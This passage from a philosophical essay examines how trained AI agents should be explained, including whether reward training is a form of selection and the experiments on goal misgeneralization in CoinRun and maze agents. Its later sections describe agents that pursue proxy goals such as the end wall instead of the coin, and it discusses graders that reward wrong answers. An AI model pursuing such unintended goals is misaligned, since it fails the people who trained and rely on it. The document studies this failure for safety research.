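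Dennett observes that when a prediction based on a system's supposed goals fails, people usually revise the goals or information they attributed to the system before they question its rationality. An observer of the coin agent would probably decide that it was trying to reach the wall, and so identify its behavioural objective, the goal that best fits what it does. But Dennett's definition requires only that attributing goals helps to predict the system, so a successful prediction doesn't show that the network contains anything that represents the wall.

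### "Just" a next-token predictor

Calling a language model "just a next-token predictor", as some people do, doesn't explain everything about it. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that description can't explain why the baseball model is bad at giving instructions for whisking an egg. They also point out that nobody is tempted to call a model just a number cruncher, even though it is fundamentally doing arithmetic.

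One of Grzankowski and colleagues' arguments concerns changes of function. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, and became a toy when its makers began selling it as one and adapting it for play. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers seem to have left the formula largely unchanged, so Grzankowski and colleagues say its function is still only to displace water. They think language models are more like Play-Doh, because after the initial training on next-token prediction, developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

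Grzankowski and colleagues also argue from a comparison with the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which selection acts only on genes. That view doesn't easily account for selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that make extra copies of themselves and often disrupt the rest of the genome. To understand them, biologists have to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on the element. The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, from interactors, such as organisms, whose success in the world determines which replicators spread. Similarly, Grzankowski and colleagues argue, describing how a model assembles text from tokens doesn't explain how it learned to organise sentences and paragraphs.

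Part of this applies to agents trained by reward. "It was trained to get reward" doesn't explain why the coin agent runs right and not left. But a language model predicts a token at every step, whereas the coin agent produces action probabilities, not reward. The equivalent of "just a next-token predictor" is therefore "just an action chooser", which is true but uninformative. "Just a reward maximiser" is a much stronger claim, and it may be false.

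The comparison with genes works less well. Genes pass from parents to offspring and compete with rival versions, but tokens and actions have no offspring. Grzankowski and colleagues point instead to a formal similarity between a simple model of reinforcement learning, in which a response becomes more likely in proportion to its past success, and the way a successful type becomes more common in a population. That model gives each response its own learning weight, whereas a neural network uses many of the same weights for all its responses.

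### Tinbergen's questions about machines

*Machine behaviour* is the broadest proposal for combining explanations of AI systems. Rahwan and colleagues compare the task to explaining birdsong, which requires explaining both how the bird learned its song and how the song evolved. They thought that by 2019 computer scientists had made substantial progress on the mechanisms and development of AI systems but had paid less attention to their function and evolutionary history.

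*Machine behaviour* gives an example of what an explanation of mechanism alone can leave out. An algorithm may rely on certain features of its input because those features mattered in an early, successful application and later programmers reused the code. A researcher could work out exactly how the algorithm uses those features without discovering why it uses them rather than others. A historical explanation also has to account for ways that behaviour can spread among machines but not among animals, since a single software update can copy a change in one driverless car to millions of others. The paper proposes a research programme and doesn't test whether people who ask all four of Tinbergen's questions predict what machines will do any better than people who ask one.

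### Two explanations of one lane change

Self-driving cars provide a more detailed example. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a program that gives both a teleological and a mechanistic explanation of the same decision. In one simulated scenario, a self-driving car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down. CEMA's teleological explanation is that changing lanes will reduce the time to the destination. Its mechanistic explanation is that the other vehicle is slower and decelerating.

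CEMA finds these causes by rewinding the scene to a moment before the lane change and simulating 100 ways in which it might have continued. The car changes lanes in some of these simulations but not in others. The car's reward has several components, including travel time, collisions and acceleration. For each component $r_i$, CEMA calculates

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}[r_i \mid \text{lane change}] - \mathbb{E}[r_i \mid \text{no lane change}],$$

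the average difference that goes with changing lanes. The component with the largest difference, positive or negative, is the main teleological cause. In this scenario, it was travel time.

For the mechanistic explanation, CEMA rewinds further and fits a simple statistical model that predicts from the vehicles' movements whether the car will change lanes. It ranks each movement by how much it contributes to the prediction, separately for the periods before and after the lane change begins. An important cause in the earlier period was that the other vehicle had been faster and had cut in, and in the later period that it was slowing down. CEMA still found the main causes when Gyevnar and colleagues increased the traffic to 20 vehicles, most of them irrelevant.

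In a study with 200 people, participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the best ones written by other participants. This shows that people like being given both kinds of cause, but ratings can't show that an explanation is true. CEMA's answers also agreed with experts' explanations of the same scenarios, which is better evidence that its explanations are true.

CEMA's "teleological" causes are goals that the car is using now. The car's planner searches through possible manoeuvres and scores them by the same reward components that CEMA reports, so the car literally changed lanes to save time. This explanation doesn't involve training history. CEMA's "mechanistic" causes are mostly the actions of other road users, and they don't include the car's internal computation.

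Calculating $w_i$ requires only a simulator and a reward function, so someone could apply the method to the coin agent. In the training levels, simulations in which the agent runs right would earn more reward than others, and the method would produce the explanation that the agent runs right to get the coin. The calculation does not test whether the agent uses the reward to choose its actions. The car's engineers already knew that the car did, because they built its planner.

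### When the mechanism affects what training rewards

So far, pluralists have assumed that people can answer each question without answering the other. This works for Mayr's warbler, because migrating doesn't change the length of the day or the severity of the winter. But Laland and colleagues argue that many organisms help create the selection that acts on them. Peacocks have long tails because peahens prefer them. That preference depends on peahens' inherited tendencies and experience, and it evolves along with the tail. Earthworms change the soil they live in, and the changed soil affects which worms do best. In such cases, the evolutionary explanation has to include facts about how the animals work and develop. Laland and colleagues add that Tinbergen's four questions don't solve the problem, because the answers still depend on one another.

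Laland and colleagues still think that biologists will always need separate answers to "how" and "why" questions, but they reject the further idea that a "why" answer can't mention the processes that "how" answers describe. Dickins and Barton (2012), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, reply that this criticism relies on Mayr's distinction and that standard theory already covers these cases. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology* makes a related point about another critic of Mayr. If causal involvement were enough to bring development into evolutionary theory, it would bring in biochemistry too. So the critic has to show that a mechanism makes a difference to what gets selected, not just that it is somewhere in the causal history.

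In reinforcement learning, an agent's current weights can make a large difference to what it learns. The policy-gradient update uses observations and actions from the current policy, so the weights affect which actions the agent tries and therefore which actions reward can reinforce.

For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for going left along a corridor and 10 for going right. If it starts out going right half the time, it will almost certainly learn to go right. Suppose a second robot has the same corridor and reward function but starts with only a 0.1% chance of going right. The probability that it never goes right in its first 100 episodes is at least $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, and each reward for going left makes going right even less likely. The second robot goes left because going left earned reward, but to explain why training reinforced going left when going right would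 have earned ten times as much, we need to know how the robot worked at the start.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much it matters that an agent generates its own data. They trained pairs of agents on Atari games. The active agent played and learned as usual. The passive agent had the same network design and learned from the same data in the same order, but its choices had no effect on that data. The passive agent generally did much worse. In another version, they copied a trained agent, stopped training the original, and kept training the copy on games the original played. The copy started with the same weights, yet its performance rapidly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

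These agents learned to estimate how much reward each action would bring. If an active agent overestimates a bad action, it tries the action and discovers the mistake. A passive agent never gets this correction. When 10–20% of the data came from the passive agent's own play, the gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in experiments on 31 tasks, using agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it.

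Neither experiment used the policy-gradient method used in CoinRun, and both measured how well agents performed, not which goals they pursued. But they show that the same rewards and data can have very different effects, depending on whether the data came from the learner's own behaviour.

Researchers can also change a language model's starting behaviour and see what reward training then achieves. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared a small Qwen model with a small Llama model. It reported that Qwen already tended to check its work and back out of unpromising approaches, and that its performance rose sharply as these habits became more common. Llama showed little of either habit throughout training. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that appear in successful attempts. That may be too strong, since an update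 can also change behaviour in situations the model hasn't met. But *How Much Backtracking is Enough* (2025) supports the general idea with experiments that added worked examples of backing out of mistakes before reward training. The training then achieved more when the amount of backtracking suited the difficulty of the task.

### What is left of the division of labour

The two questions remain distinct, and a mechanistic explanation of a finished policy still doesn't need to mention training. But besides the reward function and the training environment, a teleological explanation may need to describe how earlier versions of the policy behaved, because their behaviour determined what reward could reinforce. This is a practical reason for developers to save copies of a network during training, along with records of what it did.

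How much the feedback matters depends on the training. Laland and colleagues regard one-way causation as a special case in which feedback is small enough to ignore. Next-word prediction on a fixed collection of text is close to that case, because a model's guesses don't change the text it receives next. This may partly explain why McCoy and colleagues could predict so much from the task and the text alone.

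In CoinRun, the agent's choices affected which screens it saw and which of its jumps led to reward. But the game software placed the coins, so nothing the agent did could have produced a level with the coin in the middle. We can therefore explain, without knowing anything about the network, why training never penalised ignoring the coin. To explain why a particular agent came to rely on the wall or some other feature, we would also need to know what its earlier versions responded to.

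## Whether training by reward is a form of selection

People who explain an agent by its training often say that training selected the agent's behaviour. On the selected-effects theory of function, a part has a function only if selection, in the literal sense, kept it because of something it did. If training by reward isn't selection, the coin agent's units have no selected-effect functions, and a unit that stops responding to coins isn't malfunctioning in that sense. Reward would still have helped cause the connection between the unit and "move right", but that alone wouldn't give the connection a function.

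Training by reward may not be a form of selection, because it differs from natural selection in obvious ways. Natural selection works on a population of organisms that vary more or less at random and leave different numbers of offspring. Reward training usually adjusts a single network whose parts don't reproduce, and the algorithm calculates which way to change each weight.

### Selection without reproduction

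Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, argues that selection doesn't require reproduction. He defines a trait's function as the activity that helped it in the past, within a biological population, either to reproduce more than its rivals or to outlast them. He wants a theory that covers abilities too new for evolution to have shaped. For example, readers have a brain region that responds to written words. Neuroscientists tend to think its function is to recognise those words, but people haven't been writing long enough for natural selection to have produced it.

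Millikan's theory can account for such cases in another way, because it allows a structure to derive its function from the mechanism that produced it, as antibodies do. Garson accepts derived functions but points out that it's often unclear which mechanism is the relevant one. The reading region might derive its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating or for tracking regularities of any kind. Similarly, a unit in a trained network could derive its function from the training algorithm, but it's unclear whether the algorithm's function is to raise the score or to produce the agent its designers wanted. The two coincide in CoinRun, but not when the reward function is badly written.

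Garson's own account requires a process in which some parts last because they outcompete others. In his main example, connections from a kitten's two eyes compete, possibly for a growth substance that the receiving neurons make. When experimenters supply plenty of this substance, the usual bands of cells that favour one eye don't form, and when they remove it, connections from both eyes decay.

In drug addiction, reward strengthens drug-taking at the expense of other behaviour. Garson holds that this is enough to give drug-taking a function, which includes releasing the brain chemical dopamine, even if none of the changes in the underlying connections turns out to be a selection process. If he is correct, running to the right can have the function of earning reward whether or not anything inside the network competed.

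### Is this too generous?

Frequent use strengthens most connections in the brain. If being strengthened were enough to give something a function, almost anything the brain does would have one, including an epileptic seizure. Francis Crick complained that almost any theory of how connections form could be called a theory of selection. The philosopher Justine Kingsbury imagines rocks of different hardness on a beach. The hard ones outlast the soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness has a function.

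Garson argues that selection needs a population, and that things form a population only if they affect one another's chances of lasting. Rocks don't qualify, because each wears away at its own rate whatever happens to the others. Two unconnected pairs of neurons don't qualify either, even if one pair's link strengthens through use while the other's weakens. He calls this neural process construction, and says that it can amplify existing functions but can't create new ones.

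The restriction excludes some cases that biologists would normally call natural selection. Suppose two strains of bacteria share a test tube with unlimited food, and one divides faster. The strains don't affect each other, so by Garson's definition they aren't one population. His definition also covers only biological populations, which rules out every artificial network. But he gives this as the less important of his two reasons for excluding the rocks. The more important reason is that the rocks don't affect one another's chances, and we can also ask whether the candidates in a network do.

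### Actions compete for probability

Training by reward is a form of selection among a policy's actions. The actions' probabilities must add up to 1, so one action can become more likely only if others become less likely.

The mathematics is clearest for an agent that chooses among a few actions in a single situation. A softmax policy gives each action $a$ a score $y(a)$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

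$$p(a) = \frac{e^{y(a)}}{\sum_b e^{y(b)}}.$$

Let $A(a)$ be the action's reward minus the average reward under the current policy, $A(a) = r(a) - \sum_b p(b)\,r(b)$. When training changes the scores, the probabilities change by

$$\frac{dp(a)}{dt} = p(a)\left[\frac{dy(a)}{dt} - \sum_b p(b)\frac{dy(b)}{dt}\right],$$

so an action becomes more likely only if its score is rising faster than the average score.

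Training methods differ in how they change the scores. The natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it alters the probabilities, and for this policy it raises each score at the rate $A(a)$. Since $A$ averages to zero, the sum disappears, leaving

$$\frac{dp(a)}{dt} = p(a)\,A(a).$$

This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary theorists use to describe a population of competing types. In that use, $p(a)$ is a type's share of the population and $A(a)$ is its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

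The plain policy gradient changes an action's score mainly when the agent takes that action, so on average the score rises at the rate $p(a)A(a)$. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare the two and give the plain gradient's equation:

$$\frac{dp(a)}{dt} = p(a)\left[p(a)A(a) - \sum_b p(b)^2A(b)\right].$$

Suppose two actions have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and rewards of 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.2, so $A$ is 0.8 for the first action and −0.2 for the second. Under the replicator equation, the first action's probability grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Under the plain gradient, it grows at 0.2 × [0.16 − (0.032 − 0.128)] = 0.0512, about a third as fast. The gap widens as the better action becomes rarer, and at a probability of 0.1% the plain gradient is about 500 times slower.

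With three actions, the two methods can even disagree about the direction of change:

| Action | Probability | Reward | Replicator rate | Plain gradient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.20 | 1 | +0.162 | +0.0497 |
| Usual | 0.79 | 0 | −0.150 | −0.0504 |
| Worst | 0.01 | −1 | −0.012 | +0.0007 |

Here the plain gradient makes the worst action slightly more likely. The agent almost never takes that action, so the action's score barely changes. The usual action's score falls, and a little of the probability it loses goes to the worst action. Hennes and colleagues describe the same effect in a game of matching pennies with an added option to forfeit the round. When the opponent switched from heads to tails, a player trained by the plain gradient adapted slowly and meanwhile became more likely to forfeit.

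Under the replicator equation, a type that does worse than average always shrinks as a share of the population. A plain policy gradient doesn't guarantee this for behaviours, so it is not natural selection in its standard mathematical form. But behaviours still compete for a fixed total of probability, and reward determines which ones win in the end, which seems to be all that Garson's account requires.

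The comparison is also somewhat useful for language models. To study unreliable graders, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, group a model's answers into recurring ways of reasoning and derive a replicator-style equation for how reward training changes their shares. The equation implies that whether wrong answers become more or less common depends only on the rate at which the grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In experiments on programming tasks with deliberately added grading errors, the change from one outcome to the other came when this difference was zero, as predicted.

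### Why units are different from actions

The same equation doesn't describe the units inside the coin agent's network. Hennes and colleagues note that replicator dynamics applies to policies stored as a table, with a separate entry for each action in each situation. A deep network uses the same weights for many situations, so training can't adjust the policy for one situation without affecting it in others.

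For example, suppose a network responds in the same way to two screens that appear equally often. On the first, going right earns a reward of 1 and going left earns nothing. On the second, going left earns 0.5 and going right earns nothing. Training will make the network go right on both screens, because that earns more on average. A table would have learned to go left on the second screen, but the network goes right there because of what going right earns on the first.

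Units also receive credit differently from actions. The algorithm can compare an action's reward with the average, but a unit has no reward of its own. The gradient gives the effect of a small change in each of the unit's weights while everything else stays fixed. A unit that would be very useful if three others also changed may therefore get no credit.

Units do affect one another's chances, though. In a policy with two actions, the gradient of the log-probability of going right is one minus the probability of going right. It is 0.5 when the agent goes right half the time and 0.01 when it goes right 99% of the time. If one unit already makes the agent go right almost always, another unit that would have the same effect gets about a fiftieth of the update for each rewarded move. That looks like competition for credit, but the second unit's connections only almost stop growing. Nothing removes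 them unless the engineers have added a rule that shrinks all weights a little at each step. In Garson's terms, the units seem to result from a mixture of selection and construction. The claim that training selected a behaviour is therefore better supported than the claim that it selected a particular unit.

### Blind mutation and calculated change

Biologists usually think of mutations as blind to what the organism needs, while a gradient points towards improvement. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, show that this difference can matter less than it seems. They consider a single network and a loss $U$, a measure of error that training should reduce. The procedure has three steps:

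1. Add a small random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, to every weight.
2. If the loss has not increased, keep the change. If it has increased by $\Delta U$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$ and otherwise undo it.
3. Repeat.

The number $\beta$ sets how strict the process is. Downhill changes always survive and uphill ones survive a little less often, so the weights drift downhill. For very small mutations, the average movement of each weight $x_i$ is

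$$\frac{d\langle x_i\rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i},$$

which is gradient descent with a step size of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. If the process accepts no uphill changes at all, it still follows the gradient's direction, but the length of its steps no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

A single mutation is nearly all noise. With $\beta = 10$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and a slope of 1, the drift per step is 0.0005, a twentieth of the typical random movement. But drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while noise grows only with the square root of that number, so after 10,000 steps the weight has drifted by 5, give or take about 1.

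Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 adjustable numbers, trained to reproduce a sine curve. The average of 100 mutating networks was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. The match is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations and breaks down when they are large. It doesn't extend to evolutionary methods in which members of a population exchange information. Fitting a sine curve is also much simpler than learning a game, although the proof allows for a loss that depends on an agent's actions.

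Blind trial and error without any population can lead to the same network as calculated change. This removes one argument against calling training selection, but it doesn't prove that calculated change is selection. Trial and error tests changes and discards some of them, while a gradient calculation never builds the alternatives. This difference matters on the strong version of the selected-effects theory, which requires a trait to have beaten actual rivals, but not on the weak version. Reward training lies between the two, because the agent tries rival actions and gets different rewards for them, but the algorithm then calculates the changes to the weights.

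### Does biased variation disqualify gradient descent?

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) proposes a definition of selection that includes gradient descent. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, if some of its states last longer than others, and if each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. Natural selection is one example, but the definition doesn't mention populations or offspring.

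Arthur illustrates it with a lock that has 23 wheels of letters and opens on one phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, finding the phrase takes about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and nobody copies it.

A series of ever finer sieves, by contrast, only filters what someone poured in at the top, so it isn't cumulative selection. Engineers who train ten agents and keep the best are filtering in the same way, whatever happened during each agent's training.

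Arthur argues that ordinary gradient training meets his conditions for selection. The algorithm picks training examples at random, which makes the weights vary. Weights far from a good solution change quickly and weights near one change slowly, so good settings last longer. Small steps keep each state similar to the last. He considers the objection that this variation is biased towards improvement and so isn't fully random. He replies that counting biased searches as selection does little harm, since breeders also control the variation among their animals' offspring, and breeding is still selection.

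The comparison with breeding is only partly convincing. A breeder chooses which animals mate, while a gradient does something closer to working out which mutation would help and inserting it. The definition also gives an odd result. If an engineer calculates the gradient from all the training examples at once, the random variation disappears and the process no longer counts as cumulative selection, even if it produces much the same network. Reward training fits the definition better than the case Arthur discusses, because the agent samples its actions at random and the updates depend on which ones it tried. Arthur offers neural networks mostly to prompt further ideas, and it seems fair to treat them as a borderline case.

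### Evolution's indirect hold on what animals learn

Even if training is a kind of selection, it might be so unlike natural selection that we can learn little about it from evolution. Writers on AI safety often treat the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want as a warning about training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that training changes the weights that produce an AI system's behaviour, while evolution changes the genome, which sets up a brain's learning process and its sources of reward. People then learn most of what they come to want. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. When a person dies, everything they learned is lost except what they passed on through culture.

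Pope also thinks that the usual story misdescribes the distribution shift. People who grow up in cities learn there, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two training runs on different data than like one person trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. This is a good objection to using human desires as evidence of how a finished agent will behave in a new setting. It is weaker for a taste for fat, which is largely inherited and evolved in an environment without doughnuts.

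In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist grants that gradient descent and evolution differ, but says the lesson still holds because fitness appears nowhere in human motives. The optimist answers that this depends on how we describe what evolution selected for. We say that farmers breed cows for milk, not for "fitness". By the same standard, evolution bred people to find mates, gather food, make allies and avoid disease, and people do want those things. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and counts humans as a success even when measured by fitness. That may be right, but people can spread their genes very successfully without aiming to.

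The pessimist has better evidence in selective breeding. Experimenters who selected insects for living in small groups got insects that ate larvae rather than insects that bred less. Breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist replies that such results surprise only people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for, and that engineers can give an AI system much more detailed feedback than any organism got from evolution. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't have helped with the coin agent, because rewarding every step towards the coin would also have rewarded every step towards the wall.

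Pope prefers to compare training with learning in a single lifetime rather than with evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* makes the same comparison, and likens the genome to the code that programmers write. Their objection to the evolution analogy matters little to the question of functions, because on Garson's view of learning, a trained agent's behaviour could have functions even if its training is nothing like evolution.

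### By-products

Selection doesn't give a function to everything it leaves behind. Gould and Lewontin's standard example is the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Resting a dome on round arches always creates such spaces. Artists filled them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics.

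A network has many features like this, because it has to give probabilities for every possible screen, including those that never came up in training. One is the coin agent's habit of running past a moved coin, which training never rewarded, even if it selected running right. The units that respond to cats in image classifiers may also be by-products, since networks do better without them.

A trait can also spread because it accompanies another trait that earns reward, as a useless gene can spread by sitting next to a useful one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced such a case on purpose. They trained a small language model on examples of two characters answering multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answered correctly when a question was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B. "Bob" did the reverse.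 The questions were otherwise identical, and the model learned to answer as each character about half the time.

They then trained the model only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. It began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. Training on B questions instead had the opposite effect, and larger models showed the same pattern.

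The model's refusals on B questions never earned reward, and no alternative to them was ever penalised. Someone who saw only the finished model might well conclude, wrongly, that its trainers had rewarded refusing. Opening an answer with "I am Alice" did help to earn reward, because a model that starts that way goes on to answer A questions correctly, though the trainers didn't reward the name itself. On the selected-effects theory, the opening therefore has a function but the refusals don't. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built in the link between the two habits, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like this one. But shared weights also link habits in ordinary networks, where nobody has a list of the links.

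Their mathematical model of the experiment treats the agent as a mixture of fixed policies whose shares change under the plain gradient. The shares of policies that earn less than the best one shrink towards zero. But if two policies tie for the best, the one that starts with the larger share keeps increasing its lead, because the plain gradient raises a common policy's score faster than a rare one's. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of their shares would stay the same.

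"Go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand wall" also earned equal reward throughout the coin agent's training. A real network builds its policies as it learns, so the model is at best a rough guide to that training. If the model is roughly right, a small early tendency to head for the wall could have grown into a settled habit. Reward would then explain why both policies prevailed over wandering, but not why heading for the wall prevailed over heading for the coin.

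## What the training reward leaves open about an agent's goal

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on several games, then rearranged the objects and watched where the agents went, to find out whether agents learn to pursue what earned them reward or only a proxy for it. These experiments were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. In some of them, the training rewards were provably consistent with both the intended goal and the proxy. In others, the agents learned the proxy even though their training contained evidence against it.

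### Moved coins and moved cheese

The games came from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with software-generated levels. When Langosco and colleagues put the CoinRun coin in a random place, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. An agent that ignores coins will still hit one by accident sometimes, so they also measured how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Their agents collected the visible coin more often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end in training, so it seems to have attracted them slightly. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it, and randomising more levels helped further.

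In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment using another training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it collected only the coins in its path. When they trained an agent with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level, it learned to go to coins anywhere in the level.

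"The end of the level" could mean the end wall or as far right as possible. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But across 950 images, the critic's estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run, the estimate peaked just to the left of the wall and fell once the agent had passed through. So the actor had learned to go right, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and neither had learned much about the coin. One likely reason for the difference is that the agent couldn't get past the wall in training, so moving right never took it away from the wall.

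In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse still went to that corner when the cheese was later placed elsewhere.

In a variant of the maze, the mouse earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a random place so that position gave no clue. Langosco and colleagues then offered the mouse a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

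### Telling a goal from a habit

An agent that gets stuck in a corner earns no reward either, but that doesn't make the corner its goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore needed a definition that separates pursuing the wrong goal from merely failing. Theirs compares two accounts of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of positions and actions in an episode. One treats the policy as an "agent" pursuing some reward function $R$. The other treats it as a "device" $d$, which responds to what it observes by a fixed rule:

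$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would follow this trajectory, and $\eta(R)$ is how plausible $R$ was beforehand. The terms for devices are defined the same way. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average than $p_{\text{dev}}$ for its trajectories.

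They tested the definition on a 20 × 20 grid, using trajectories they had scripted. The first two columns are negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better account.

| Scripted behaviour | Agent account | Device account | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
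| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row shows goal misgeneralization, and its trajectories are about 8 million times as probable under the agent account as under the device account. The third row shows a loss of ability, which the definition correctly excludes.

The grid was a favourable case, though. The list of possible goals included every accessible square, so it contained the goal's old location, and the devices could detect only the type of cell in front of them. Nobody knows how to list every goal a CoinRun agent might have, or how plausible each one is. Langosco and colleagues accept that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The starting plausibilities can also determine the answer. For example, a policy that always presses "right" might be a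 device with a very simple rule or an agent whose goal is the right-hand edge.

Once a policy counts as an agent, the same approach gives the probability of each goal, $\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$. If two goals make a trajectory equally probable, observing it doesn't change their relative probability. So someone who watches the coin agent only on its training levels can't learn whether it is heading for the coin or the wall.

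Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reward. In the new setting, the system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. In one of their examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it isn't given, and in training it can follow an expert that visits them in the right order. The agent got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down, which is a loss of ability. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles and followed it, losing points. Other researchers had trained this agent for their own purposes, and it received its past rewards as input, so in principle it could have detected the mistake.

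Neither definition requires the agent to represent its goal, because both concern only its behavioural objective.

### The same updates from different rewards

Suppose an engineer replaces the rule "10 points for touching the coin" with "10 points for reaching the spot by the end wall where the coin always sits". Every score in the training log stays the same, and so does the finished network.

To prove this, let $\theta_k$ stand for everything the training program has stored after $k$ updates, including the weights of the actor and the critic. Fix the random numbers that determine the levels and the agent's choices. The program then repeats two steps:

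1. The current policy plays a batch of episodes $B_k$, which depends only on $\theta_k$ and the random numbers.
2. The algorithm calculates $\theta_{k+1} = F(\theta_k, B_k, R(B_k))$, where $R(B_k)$ is the list of rewards in that batch.

Let $R'$ be another reward function that gives the same reward as $R$ at every step of every episode played in training. Suppose we run the program once with each, starting from the same $\theta_0$. If the two runs have the same $\theta_k$, they produce the same batch $B_k$. Since $R(B_k) = R'(B_k)$, they also produce the same $\theta_{k+1}$. By induction, the runs match after every update and end with the same network.

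The argument holds for any training method in which the reward function affects the network only through the scores. So whether the coin agent runs past a moved coin or goes to it, we can't explain its behavior by saying that training used the coin rule rather than the end-of-level rule, because either rule would have produced the same network.

There are usually more than two candidate goals. Shah and colleagues describe a simple program that learns to book flights by fitting weights for cost, stops and night flights to a customer's past choices. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The weights 1, −5 and 2 predict her past choices equally well, because she took the only non-stop flight each time. But a program with this second set of weights would seek out expensive night flights.

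Once its weights are fixed, a trained agent has a definite probability of going to a moved coin. The explanation for that probability has to come from inductive bias and chance, which decide between goals that the rewards don't distinguish. In CoinRun, for example, the actor and the critic learned from the same episodes and rewards and shared part of a network, yet they came to rely on different proxies.

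Langosco and colleagues expect inductive bias to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent gets feedback about it more often. These are reasonable guesses, but they don't yet let us predict which goal an agent will learn. Few people could have said beforehand, for example, that the mouse would prefer yellow to lines.

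Randomising the coin's position works because the two rules, which otherwise score the same, get different scores on levels with the coin in the middle and so lead to different updates. With 2% of levels randomised, an agent that always missed the moved coins would lose 2% of its possible reward, or 0.2 points per episode on average. In CoinRun, this small difference was enough to change what most agents learned.

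### What is the frog snapping at?

Philosophers have argued about a similar ambiguity for decades. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and in its natural habitat such things are usually flies. If the brain state that triggers the snap represents flies, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, but not if the state represents small, dark, moving things.

Teleological theories of mental content are meant to settle such questions by the state's function, usually understood as the effect it was selected for. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't settle them. If all the small dark things in a pond are flies, then frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at small dark things catch the same food and leave the same number of offspring. Fodor's *Against Darwinism* contrasts this with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. Even if the plants that sell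 best always have elaborate roots, she selects for price and not for roots, because price is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so Fodor thinks nothing makes it select for one of two traits that always occur together rather than the other.

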